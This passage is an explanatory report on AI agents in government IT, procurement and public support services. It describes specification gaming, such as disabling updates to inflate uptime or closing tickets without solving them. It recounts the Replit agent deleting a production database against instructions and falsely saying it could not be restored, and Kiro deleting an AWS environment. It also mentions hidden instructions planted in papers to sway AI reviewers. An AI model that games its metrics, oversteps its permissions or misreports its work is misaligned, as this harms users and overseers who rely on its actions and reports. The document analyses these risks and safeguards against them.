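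#### When the goal is uptime

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time it is running, might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means achieving the goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose. They offer it as a hypothetical example and report no real case.

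Suppose a server restarts for ten minutes once a month to finish installing updates. Its uptime over 30 days is 99.977%. An agent that turns off the updates raises this to 100%, but leaves the server with a growing number of known flaws that an intruder could use. These flaws don't affect the uptime figure until someone breaks in. An agent can cause this harm without an attacker misleading it, unlike the update agent in the agencies' other scenario, which a user persuades to delete firewall logs.

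Instructing the agent to "never disable updates" would help, but the agent could still postpone every restart, which leaves many updates half installed. A better measure would exclude planned maintenance from downtime and count how many days each server is behind on its updates. The organisation can also deny the agent permission to change the update settings. The agencies recommend both explicit prohibitions and constraints that an agent cannot override, and advise developers to test for security as well as performance.

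A help desk that judges an agent on tickets closed can create the same problem, because the agent can improve its score by closing tickets without solving the users' problems.

### One outage, from alert to rollback

Unlike scheduled updates, repairs often begin with incomplete evidence and pressure to act fast. In one hypothetical case, a tax agency's website and payment system share a database server that accepts up to 500 connections at a time. The website receives 200 requests a second, and each normally holds a connection for half a second. At seven in the morning, the agency releases a new version of the site with a bug that makes each request hold its connection for three seconds.

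1. **Alert.** Monitoring software detects that about one request in six is failing, and starts the agent.
2. **Log search.** The agent finds thousands of errors reporting that no database connection is free.
3. **Hypothesis.** It concludes that a busy filing day has brought too many visitors.
4. **Change.** It raises the limit from 500 connections to 1,000.
5. **Check.** The errors stop within a minute, and the agent closes the incident.
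6. **Rollback.** Twenty minutes later the extra connections exhaust the server's memory. The database crashes and takes the payment system down with it. A technician restores the old limit in seconds, but staff spend the day working out which payments went through.

The evidence for the right diagnosis was available at the third step. By Little's law, the average number of connections in use equals the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each request holds its connection. Normally that is 200 × 0.5 = 100. With the bug it is 200 × 3 = 600, more than the limit. A large rise in visitors could produce the same errors, but the request log would have shown the usual 200 requests a second. The right repair was to restore the previous version of the website.

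The wrong diagnosis did no harm until the fourth step, when the agent acted on it and removed a limit that was protecting the server's memory. Requiring prior approval for that step might not have helped, because a technician who sees "No free connections; raise the limit?" has good reason to click yes. To catch the error, she would need to see the other possible cause and the agent's evidence for ruling it out, and the agent had none.

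The check missed the problem because it measured only the symptom, and only for a minute. A check that also covered the server's memory and the payment system would have shown the problem growing. Rollback has limits too. If the new version had stored tax returns in a new format, the old version might have been unable to read the returns filed since seven o'clock. Staff should test for this before the release.

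The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person, and that operators be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing a database server that handles tax payments would not qualify, even if the agent had diagnosed the fault correctly.

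### What tests of repair agents measure

Researchers test repair agents by building a copy of a cloud system, breaking something on purpose and giving the agent access. *AIOpsLab*, a test of this kind from Microsoft and several universities (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), has 48 problems of four types: detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty part, identifying the cause and repairing it. IBM's *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) began with 94 scenarios covering outages, compliance with security rules and cloud costs.

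In the first published results, the best agent in AIOpsLab solved just under 60% of the problems. In ITBench, the best agents resolved 13.8% of the outage scenarios, 25.2% of the security-rule scenarios and none of the cost scenarios. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because AIOpsLab's total includes problems in which the agent only has to detect whether there is a fault, which is much easier than fixing one. The models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the scores are a baseline and don't show how well the best agents of late 2026 would do.

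A higher score would still not show how much damage an agent does when it fails. Suppose agent A repairs 80% of faults, passes 15% to a person and makes 5% worse, while agent B repairs 85% and makes 15% worse. B has the higher success rate, but most agencies should prefer A. Tests also have to cover the systems where damage could appear and run long enough to detect it. In the tax agency's outage, a test that checked only the website and ended one minute after the change would have recorded a success. An agency choosing an agent would do well to ask for the number of harmful changes per hundred runs as well as the share of faults repaired.

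### Modernising old code

Many government systems run on programs that are decades old. An agent can read such a program, explain what it does, rewrite it in a modern language and test the result. It works on a copy, so its mistakes don't affect the live system until someone puts the new version into use.

FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service has invested in AI that translates old code, but gives no measured result for the translation. Richelle Gibson, a deputy director at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), estimated that staff save eight hours of coding a week, according to MeriTalk's *VA’s OIT Staff Saving 8 Hours a Week With AI, Official Says* (2026). She was more tentative than the headline: "I think, they averaged eight hours a week they're not spending on coding." She did not explain how the department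 measured this, or how much of the saved time now goes into checking what the AI wrote.

Leaving old systems alone is also risky. Will also reports that the Technology Modernization Fund is putting $52.3 million into replacing the payroll system at the Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center. The fund warns that the ageing system could fail and delay pay for hundreds of thousands of federal employees, and that fewer and fewer programmers understand its code. It describes the replacement as a platform built around AI and automation, but it is unclear from this description whether agents will write any of it.

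Payroll is a good example of what can go wrong in a code translation. The old program may contain a rule for rounding half cents that nobody documented. If the new version rounds the other way, 300,000 employees could each be paid a cent too much or too little on 26 paydays a year, a total error of $78,000. A mistranslated rule for back pay would affect fewer people but could cost each of them thousands of dollars. The standard safeguard is to run both programs on the same past pay periods and compare every payslip. A person then reviews the differences, which is easier than reading a million lines of code.

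Some governments are also encouraging staff who are not programmers to build software. The State Department's project will let employees create their own agents. In South Korea, the science ministry planned a workshop in April 2026 to teach officials "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it, according to Global Government Forum. The ministry's in-house AI team has already deployed an agent that searches social media and other sources for AI trends and sends agencies a report every morning. That agent does not manage IT systems, but if hundreds of officials build their own tools, the IT department will be responsible for keeping them secure and updated, often without knowing they exist.

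### Investigating security alerts

An agent that handles security alerts can leave an intruder in the network by dismissing a real alert, or cause an outage by cutting off a healthy server in response to a false one.

False alarms are the main argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real attacks, and the agent correctly judges 99% of the attacks and 99% of the harmless events. The agent will catch about ten attacks and also flag about 100 harmless events. If it disconnects a device for every event it flags, about ten out of eleven disconnections will be mistakes.

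The State Department has tested an agent on a narrower job, analyzing malicious software. In FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers*, Ray Romano of the department's cyber investigations division says the agent can sort through the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, compared with four days for a person. The agent ran only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Before giving the agent to staff, the department was checking its findings against completed investigations to measure the error rate. Romano did not give that rate, and the value of the time saving depends on it.

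Chris Kraft, the chief information officer of the US Secret Service, suggests in Federal News Network's *Power in modern automation* (2026) that agents looking for unusual activity could take lower-level actions automatically and recommend higher-level ones for approval. Blocking a suspicious email might be a lower-level action, and disconnecting a server a higher-level one. Kraft was discussing a possibility and did not claim that the Secret Service works this way.

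Officials disagree about whether people can keep approving agents' actions. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, who said in October that the government no longer has the resources to do so. He wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us", but only if they have minimal privileges and run on networks that the agency has analysed and monitors continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop because the security threat from AI is already real.

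### Two destructive cases

The two best-documented cases of agents destroying systems they were meant to work on both come from private companies.

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, was using it to build an application. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

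Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but he had not removed its technical permission to make them, so the database still accepted its commands. Separate databases for development and live use would have kept a mistake in development away from the live data. The backup worked, but Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed the agent's claim that it would not. A person should therefore test that a system can be restored before an agent gets access to it.

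The other case occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption occurred the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

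The two accounts are compatible, because the access settings made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but an experienced one might have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon's explanation identifies a fault that needed fixing but does not show that the agent's choice was sensible. After the incident, the company required a second person to review access to production systems, which can stop a bad change whether an engineer or an agent proposes it.

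No similar incident in government is well documented. One likely reason is that few government agents have been able to cause one. The Army and Air Force assistants mostly answer questions, and the State Department tested its malware agent in isolation. Another likely reason is that an agency that restores a deleted system overnight has little reason to announce it. An agency can still estimate its own exposure by listing every agent account that can delete a production system and checking whether staff can restore each of those systems without the agent's help.

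## Agents in procurement: from market research to payment

A signed contract gives the supplier rights, so an agency cannot reverse it as easily as staff can restore a deleted database from a backup. Only certain officials may sign. The publicly documented government tools are used before and after signing to look up prices, draft documents, assess bids and suggest contracts to cancel. According to their published descriptions, none of them can award a contract or release a payment.

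The table follows a purchase through eight stages.

| Stage | Furthest documented government use | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Pilot at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Looks things up |
| Requirements | Army tools, in trials since January 2026 | Drafts |
| Solicitation (the invitation to bid) | Army MAX, a pilot | Drafts |
| Bid evaluation | Army test on three real bids | Drafts an assessment |
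| Award | None known; Albania has announced one | – |
| Contract changes | None known | – |
| Invoices | Data extraction, in development at the General Services Administration (GSA) | Reads and copies |
| Termination | Contract-review script at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 2025 | Recommends |

### Research, requirements and solicitation

Before the US Army invites bids, its staff assemble hundreds of pages that describe what it wants and how the purchase complies with the law. If one document lists 400 radios and another lists 450, bidders ask questions, the purchase stalls, and a losing bidder may file a protest, a formal legal challenge. In January 2026, three Army contracting centres began testing AI prototypes that apply a change across all the documents. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, published by DVIDS, the military's own news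 service, says they can cut the work from weeks to hours or minutes. One prototype had already helped produce two contracts for supplies.

The Army gives no figure for the time staff spend checking the result. This time matters because such a tool changes the kind of error they have to look for. If it copies a wrong quantity into every document, there is no mismatch between documents that might alert a reader.

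Users still download the finished files and move them into the contract-writing system by hand. Patrick Colleran, who directs acquisition management at the office responsible for the tools, wants the tools to fill in the solicitation directly. That would save little time per purchase, but it would give the AI permission to write in the official contract file. The Army is also piloting Army MAX, a platform for buying services. It grew out of work on an automated solicitation tool, according to *Army Pilots AI-Assisted Army MAX Platform to Accelerate Service Acquisitions* (Jamison, 2026).

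Civilian agencies are at a similar point. GSA's 2025 inventory lists AI tools for researching the price of services, coaching staff who write requirements and finding prohibited items in its online catalogue, all in pre-deployment. The purchasing tools GSA had already deployed do narrower jobs, such as sorting past transactions into spending categories and judging the quality of product photos. The inventory classifies one tool, FAS Vision Agentforce, as "Agentic AI". This tool, also in pre-deployment, would answer customers' questions about orders and open a case when a delivery is wrong, so it would serve people who have already bought something.

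By August 2026 GSA and the White House budget office had built a government-wide platform called SAG. GSA's *ATRW* (2026), a training notice, says the platform helps contracting staff "plan and execute procurements" but doesn't specify which steps it can execute. In MeriTalk's *Federal IT Leaders Say Acquisition Reform Is Driving Faster Tech Delivery*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chief information officer says staff are piloting AI for market research and purchasing documents. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection reported that purchases had become 30% faster. He credited improved purchasing systems, and the agency was also adopting central contracts and rewritten rules, so the figure doesn't measure AI's contribution.

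Public inventories may omit some uses. Jennifer Rostami, an assistant commissioner at GSA, told a conference in June 2026 that the inventories do not capture how agencies are experimenting, MeriTalk reported. A National Guard official at the same conference described how agents could study old solicitations and suggest better requirements, but he named no agent in use.

Staff losses give agencies a strong reason to go further. GSA lost 30% of its purchasing staff in 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul*. If the amount of work stayed constant, each remaining employee would have 43% more to do. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA’s To-Do List by December* reports that GSA has also planned a purchasing platform for up to 250,000 users and will judge it partly by how many contracts each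 officer manages. That number can rise whether officers work faster or read less of each contract.

### Evaluating bids: the White Sands case

The best-documented dispute over AI in bid evaluation concerns a contract worth about $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army chose Southwest Range Services over TRAX International. In purchases like this, an evaluation board writes a report on each bid's strengths and weaknesses, and an official called the source selection authority picks the winner.

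TRAX protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which agreed that the Army had wrongly assigned TRAX a weakness but called the error harmless. TRAX then sued. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) quotes the complaint, which called the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" with invented references to TRAX's proposal. The Army replied that the source selection authority had not used AI. TRAX objected that the Army's reply did not cover the board, whose findings the authority had adopted.

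The court case revealed that an Army analyst, told to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for future purchases, had run it on three bids in this one. At first the government said that the board had seen only one of the AI reports and had found it unusable. Later declarations showed that the other two, on TRAX and the winner, had gone to the contracting officer and two board members. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, the US Court of Federal Claims put all three reports in the official record because officials had considered them, whether or not they had relied on them. The government also said the reports came after the board had finished, but the court thought this unlikely because one of them overlapped with the board's final text.

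TRAX still lost. Parts of the Army's evaluation were nearly identical to the AI's, but the court held in September 2026 that "more is needed" to prove improper reliance, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. TRAX had not connected the AI to errors that undermined the award. On 5 October the court asked for more information about the government's declarations.

Similar text is weaker evidence than it looks, since two careful readers of one bid will list many of the same strengths. An invented reference is much better evidence, because someone who had opened the proposal would be unlikely to write it. Losing bidders can rarely find an invented reference without seeing the AI's report, so the order to disclose the reports may matter more to future bidders than TRAX's defeat. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Defense Department is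 increasingly using AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. Federal News Network found no federal purchasing rule specifically about such use.

### Contract changes and invoices

A careful office compares each invoice with the contract and the delivery record before paying it. A script can do this when all three are structured database entries. Language models help when the invoice is a scanned page or an email, and GSA is developing a tool to extract the data from such documents. Staff also spend 45 to 60 minutes typing in the details of each contract, and another GSA project aims to cut that time by 80%.

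An agent could also respond to what it finds. Suppose a contract covers 100 laptops, but the supplier delivers and invoices for 120. An agent might ask the supplier to correct the invoice, arrange to return 20 laptops, or draft a change to the contract so that the numbers agree. If its goal is to clear unpaid invoices, changing the contract is the quickest option, but it turns an unauthorised delivery into a regular purchase. No account should be able to both change a contract and release the payment, just as no account should be able to both approve and audit payments. This separation also limits the damage if someone takes control of the agent, a scenario that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe for a procurement agent.

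### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella would manage and award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free of corruption" (MercoPress, *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders*, 2025). If Diella did award these contracts, it would be the clearest case anywhere of an AI agent with authority to spend public money.

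There is much less evidence of what Diella has done in procurement so far. It began in January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 official documents carried its digital seal, according to a conference biography, eBiz Forum's *Diella*. All of that is customer support. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* describes a purchasing platform of the same name and quotes Rama saying it will cover everything from market research to contract monitoring. Albania aims to make purchasing fully digital before 2030. None of these accounts mentions a specific tender that Diella has evaluated or awarded.

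Diella has a ministerial title, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for the AI minister, Tirana Times reported.

Even if Diella worked, bribes could still influence tenders, because people would still have to write the requirements, choose and weight the criteria, and set the system's instructions. For example, a corrupt official who could specify a pump that only one company makes would not need to influence the scoring.

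### The Veterans Affairs contract-review script

The best publicly documented use of AI in procurement is in ending contracts. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, started at the VA on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and finished the first version of an AI review tool on his second day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the tool's code and results and published its findings in June 2025.

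The script did the same thing for every contract:

1. It took the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, and asked an OpenAI model for ten items, among them the supplier, a description and the total value.
2. It sent the same 10,000 characters again with a set of criteria, and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.
3. It produced a list with the munchable contracts at the top, which Lavingia gave to VA employees.

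Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the tool's prompt. The prompt instructed the model not to flag direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, or consultants whose work employees could not take over. The model was supposed to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", anything staff could easily do themselves, and a long list of "soft services". These criteria conflicted, because the prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management" as a soft service, and in hospitals that term largely means maintaining medical equipment.

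The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The errors that ProPublica found were of several kinds:

| Contract | What the model concluded | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 contracts | Each was worth $34 million | Some were worth as little as $35,000 |
| Internet service for VA offices | Too far from patient care, and staff could provide it | The VA needs internet access |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts, which move patients | Munchable, though it had found no details of the contract | The lifts are critical safety devices |
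| Audits and compliance reviews | Soft services | The prompt explicitly exempted them |

The 1,100 wrong values add up to $37 billion. The model sometimes read an outdated version of the contract or took an unrelated number from the page, although a public database already held the correct values. A line of code that counted repeated values would have exposed the problem, because a thousand different contracts would not all have the same value.

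The model also had no description of how the VA works or which contracts the law requires, and it flagged a core part of the department's purchasing system. Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after seeing mistakes, but every correction ProPublica found addressed cases where the model had flagged too little, which lengthens the list without necessarily making it more accurate.

#### What happened to the contracts

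ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This does not show that the script caused the cancellations. The VA, which had 76,000 contracts, said it had ended nearly 600. If it had picked those at random, about 16 would have been among any 2,000 contracts. The true overlap may be much larger, since the two dozen are only the ones reporters could find, but the VA has not released the details needed to check.

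A VA spokesman called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. Lavingia acknowledged that the code made mistakes, which he blamed on a lack of time and an old model the VA already had under contract. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said VA staff corrected the wrong values and people reviewed every contract before the VA terminated it.

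The quality of that review is unclear. VA staff said that in a round of DOGE cuts before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

#### Why it was a script

Lavingia's tool was not an agent, because it made two language model calls per contract in a fixed order. When it found no information on the ceiling lifts, it could not open the rest of the file or contact the hospital.

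An agent with permission to read more might have done better, because it could have looked up contract values in the public database and searched page 40 for a description of the work. But it might still have flagged the internet service, because the criteria would have been just as vague.

Letting the tool cancel contracts would have been dangerous even with a better model. VA staff could correct a wrong value on a list before anyone acted on it. If the tool had sent termination notices, suppliers would have begun to stop work and claim their costs, and under US rules an agency can reinstate a terminated contract only if the supplier agrees. Hospitals might not have learned of the mistake until a service was missed, such as a lift inspection.

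### Why an accurate screen flags mostly good contracts

Even with clearer criteria and a newer model, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, as they do with security alerts. Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 contracts are wasteful, and a screen correctly judges 90% of the wasteful contracts and 90% of the good ones. It would flag 180 wasteful contracts and 980 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
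|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged contracts, about 16%, are wasteful. The rest are good contracts, which are so common that the tenth flagged by mistake far outnumber the wasteful ones. For half the flags to be right, the screen would have to clear more than 98% of the good contracts.

This list is quite useful for choosing which contracts to review. If a proper review takes two hours, staff can find 180 wasteful contracts in 2,320 hours by reviewing the 1,160 on the list, instead of spending 20,000 hours on all 10,000. If the agency cancelled every contract on the list without review, it would end 980 that it needs.

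A second screen helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Running another 90% screen on the 1,160 flagged contracts would leave 162 wasteful and 98 good ones, so 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. Asking the same model to reread the same 2,500 words would help much less, because whatever misled it the first time is still there. The second check has to bring in new information, such as the full contract or a call to the ward that uses the equipment.

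### Who may award a contract

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, only a contracting officer may sign, change or end a contract for the government. Each contracting officer is a person with a written appointment that states the limits of their authority. In competitive purchases, the official who chooses the winner, called the source selection authority, must use "independent judgment" and document the decision. Officials may read an AI's draft, but an official who signs it without reading it has arguably not exercised any judgment.

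These rules also put suppliers at risk. If a company's AI purchasing agent emails "we accept your offer", the company may well be bound, because the supplier could reasonably believe the agent had authority. But the US government is generally bound only by people who actually have authority, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). A supplier who ships goods because a government AI agent accepted its offer may not have a binding contract unless a contracting officer approves the deal afterwards.

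EU law focuses on how public buyers decide. The 2014 directive on public procurement requires them to treat bidders equally and act transparently. They must publish their award criteria in advance. If a losing bidder asks, they must explain within 15 days why they rejected its bid and what relative advantages the winning bid had. If a bid seems abnormally low, they must ask the bidder for an explanation before rejecting it.

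The directive allows automatic ranking in electronic auctions, where software re-ranks bids as suppliers lower their prices, using a formula that every bidder has seen. It excludes work such as architectural design from these auctions because a formula cannot rank it. A language model can score an architect's proposal, but there is no formula to publish. If the model gives two identical bids different scores because of the order in which it read them, the buyer has not treated them equally. Asking the model to explain its score may not help, because it can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the number.

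A related directive imposes similar duties on utilities in water, energy and transport, including some private ones with exclusive rights. It doesn't cover telecoms companies, so they have much more freedom to let an agent choose their suppliers.

### How bidders adapt

Suppliers respond quickly once they know how a buyer reviews contracts. After Lavingia published his script, VA contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts off the list, or why they had lost them. The published code showed that the model judged only the opening pages, so a supplier could have put "directly supports patient care" in the first paragraph of its next contract without changing the service.

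Machine-written bids also give procurement offices more to read. If a model can draft a 40-page proposal in an afternoon, companies will bid for work they would once have ignored. An office that used to get five bids may get fifty, totaling 2,000 pages, and will be tempted to have a model read them. Jeffrey Koses, a senior procurement executive at GSA, said the agency doesn't want purchasing to become a contest over "who can write the best prompt".

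He was responding to concerns about AI hallucinations and the rise in protests that cite nonexistent cases. In May 2025 GAO warned Raven Investigations, a security company, that it could impose sanctions for such citations. That September GAO dismissed protests by another company, Oready, for continuing to file them. Invented cases are fairly easy to catch because a lawyer can look each one up, but catching an invented past project in a bid requires calling the supposed customer.

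Some writers put instructions to the evaluating model in their documents. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions, some in white text or tiny type, telling AI reviewers to praise them. A bidder could do the same in a proposal. Software can expose hidden passages by comparing the text a person sees with the text the model receives, but it does not help against persuasive wording in the visible text.

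### Experiments with models as buyers and evaluators

No published trial has tested language models on a large set of real government bids with known correct results. The closest evidence comes from simulated markets and from tests in which models grade other models' writing.

For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or home repairs and agents for 300 businesses sent them offers. Every model they tested tended to accept the first offer it received, and they found that this gave a fast reply a 10 to 30 times advantage over better quality. This bias would matter a good deal in small purchases, where an agent asks several shops for a quote and the first to answer might win. It would matter less in a formal tender, because the buyer opens all bids after a deadline. The models date from 2025, and newer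 ones may be less biased towards the first offer.

The order in which options are presented can affect a model's choice even when it sees all of them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. The researchers had picked pairs of similar quality, which makes changed verdicts more likely, but the leading bids in a tender are often close too. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the finding is a reason to run the same test on a current model rather than an estimate of that model's bias.

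*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents on a mock web store that arranged products at random. Agents favoured some positions on the page, but the preferred positions differed between models, so an agency that replaced its model could unknowingly change which bidders benefit. Small changes to product descriptions also substantially increased some sellers' share of purchases. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) found that models choosing between products preferred those with machine-written descriptions more strongly than people did. If the same holds for bids, a company that writes its proposal without AI would be at a disadvantage regardless of the quality of its work.

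A procurement office can test a model for order bias before relying on it. With five bids, five of the 120 possible orders are enough to put each bid in each position once. A score that changes with position should not decide an award. To test for style bias, staff can have a model rewrite a bid without changing any facts and see whether the score rises. Neither test would have caught the false weakness that the Army assigned to TRAX, so someone still has to check the evaluation against the page of the proposal it cites.

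## Agents in customer support: answering and acting for the public

Agencies use AI in procurement mainly on documents that their staff read before acting. In customer support, a member of the public may file a tax return or give up a claim because of an answer no employee has seen. Most of the public systems with published results answer questions or look up records. Few can change anything, and those seem mostly to follow fixed scripts.

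### Information, records and changes

A support line offers three services, which need different safeguards.

| Service | Example | Proof of identity | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Explaining who qualifies for a pension | None | The caller acts on a wrong answer |
| Finding the caller's record | Checking whether a claim has arrived | Enough to match the caller to one file | A stranger hears private details |
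| Changing the record | Paying a benefit into a new bank account | Strong, because an impostor could profit | Money stops, or goes to a thief |

The harm an error does to any one caller increases from the first row to the last. But a wrong general answer can do more harm in total than a wrong change, because the system may repeat it to everyone who asks. For example, a wrong filing deadline could lead to small fines for ten thousand people, whereas a misdirected payment deprives one pensioner of a month's income.

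Voices and faces have become weak proof of identity. Investigators at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, have seen criminals use deepfakes to try to redirect benefit payments, according to ExecutiveGov's *SSA, Federal Partners Combatting Deepfake & AI-Driven Fraud*. Deepfakes are synthetic copies of a real person's voice or likeness. An attacker could also skip the identity check by taking over the support agent, a scenario described in joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

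Stricter checks also block genuine customers. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from the US association for older people, describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town who needed to give SSA her new bank details. She could not reach a person on the local or national number, and she says a promised callback never came. The website did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out. Her payments had stopped by then, and the nearest field office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem.

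Suppose an agency gets 100,000 requests a year to change bank details, of which 100 are fraudulent. A check that stops 99% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest would let one fraudster through and turn away about 2,000 genuine customers. The check may well be worth having, but only if those customers can reach someone who can help them.

### Which systems can act

| System | Furthest thing it does | Latest published status |
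|---|---|---|
| SSA phone line, US | Gives claim status and orders replacement Medicare cards | In use, about 40% of calls in fiscal 2026 |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) voice bots, US | Set up payment plans after an identity check | In use since 2022 |
| Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), "Charlie" | Answers from scripts | Audited in 2025 |
| CRA generative chatbot | Answers from public web pages | Beta since March 2025 |
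| GOV.UK assistant, UK | Meant to guide jobseekers through services | Pilot announced in January 2026 |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Issues an income certificate on request | Beta since September 2025 |
| Octopus Energy, UK | Drafts replies to customers' emails | In use in 2023 |
| Vodafone's SuperTOBi | Handles customers' enquiries by chat | In use in 2024 |

According to published descriptions, the SSA system is a chatbot joined to some older scripted services, although it is often called an AI agent. The chatbot answers 74 frequently asked questions, and the scripts handle jobs such as sending a form. SSA is still working out how to approach agentic AI, according to ExecutiveGov, and asked companies for ideas in August 2026.

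The most autonomous system at the Social Security Administration (SSA) processes claims and does not talk to the public. SSA (2026) announced in June that it had processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims automatically from application to decision, and that it was extending the method to some retirement claims. The announcement does not mention a language model, and fixed rules may well be enough for simple claims.

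The IRS bots do change records. Since June 2022, callers have been able to create a PIN using details from a recent tax bill and then set up a payment plan. According to the IRS, by September 2023 its voice bots and chatbots had helped 13 million taxpayers and set up about $151 million in payment plans. If the average plan was for $3,000, that is around 50,000 plans, so more than 99% of the people helped got something else, probably an answer to a question. Cohn (2026) warned in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect replies from the agency's chat services could lead people to file incorrect returns.

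Ukraine's government launched Diia.AI as the first national AI agent to deliver a public service. A user asks for an income certificate in ordinary language, and the system requests it and delivers it to the user's account. The agent acts for the user but doesn't change the income record, so the main risk is giving the certificate to the wrong person. A British project is at an earlier stage. The UK government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant that would guide people through several steps of finding work or training, and the announcement included no results.

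The two companies' figures are better but need careful reading. Octopus Energy's chief executive said in 2023 that 80% of customers were satisfied with emails drafted by AI, compared with 65% for emails written by trained staff. But employees checked the AI's drafts, and the AI may have been given easier questions. Vodafone reported in 2024 that its assistant in Portugal had raised the share of enquiries solved first time from 15% to 60%. This figure at least concerns solving problems, though the company didn't say how it decided that an enquiry was solved.

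### Containment, resolution and accuracy

Call centres use three measures that people easily confuse:

- The containment rate is the share of calls that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved.
- The resolution rate is the share of calls after which the caller's problem is solved and stays solved.
- Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct.

Suppose a support line gets 1,000 calls and 400 of them end without reaching a human, so the containment rate is 40%. Of those 400 callers, 100 call back about the same problem and another 60 leave believing a wrong answer. The automated system gave the other 240 callers what they needed, so its correct resolution rate is 24% of all calls.

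These numbers aren't enough to calculate accuracy, because a person may call back after a correct answer that was too vague to use. Accuracy would be 85% (340 out of 400) if all 100 repeat callers had heard correct answers, and 60% if they had all heard wrong ones.

The repeat calls may not change the containment rate. If 40 of the 100 second calls also end without a human, the line records 440 contained calls out of 1,100, which is still 40%. A manager would have to link calls from the same person to see the problem. The 60 callers who believed a wrong answer have no reason to complain, so someone has to find them by reading a sample of transcripts or calling the line with questions whose answers are already known.

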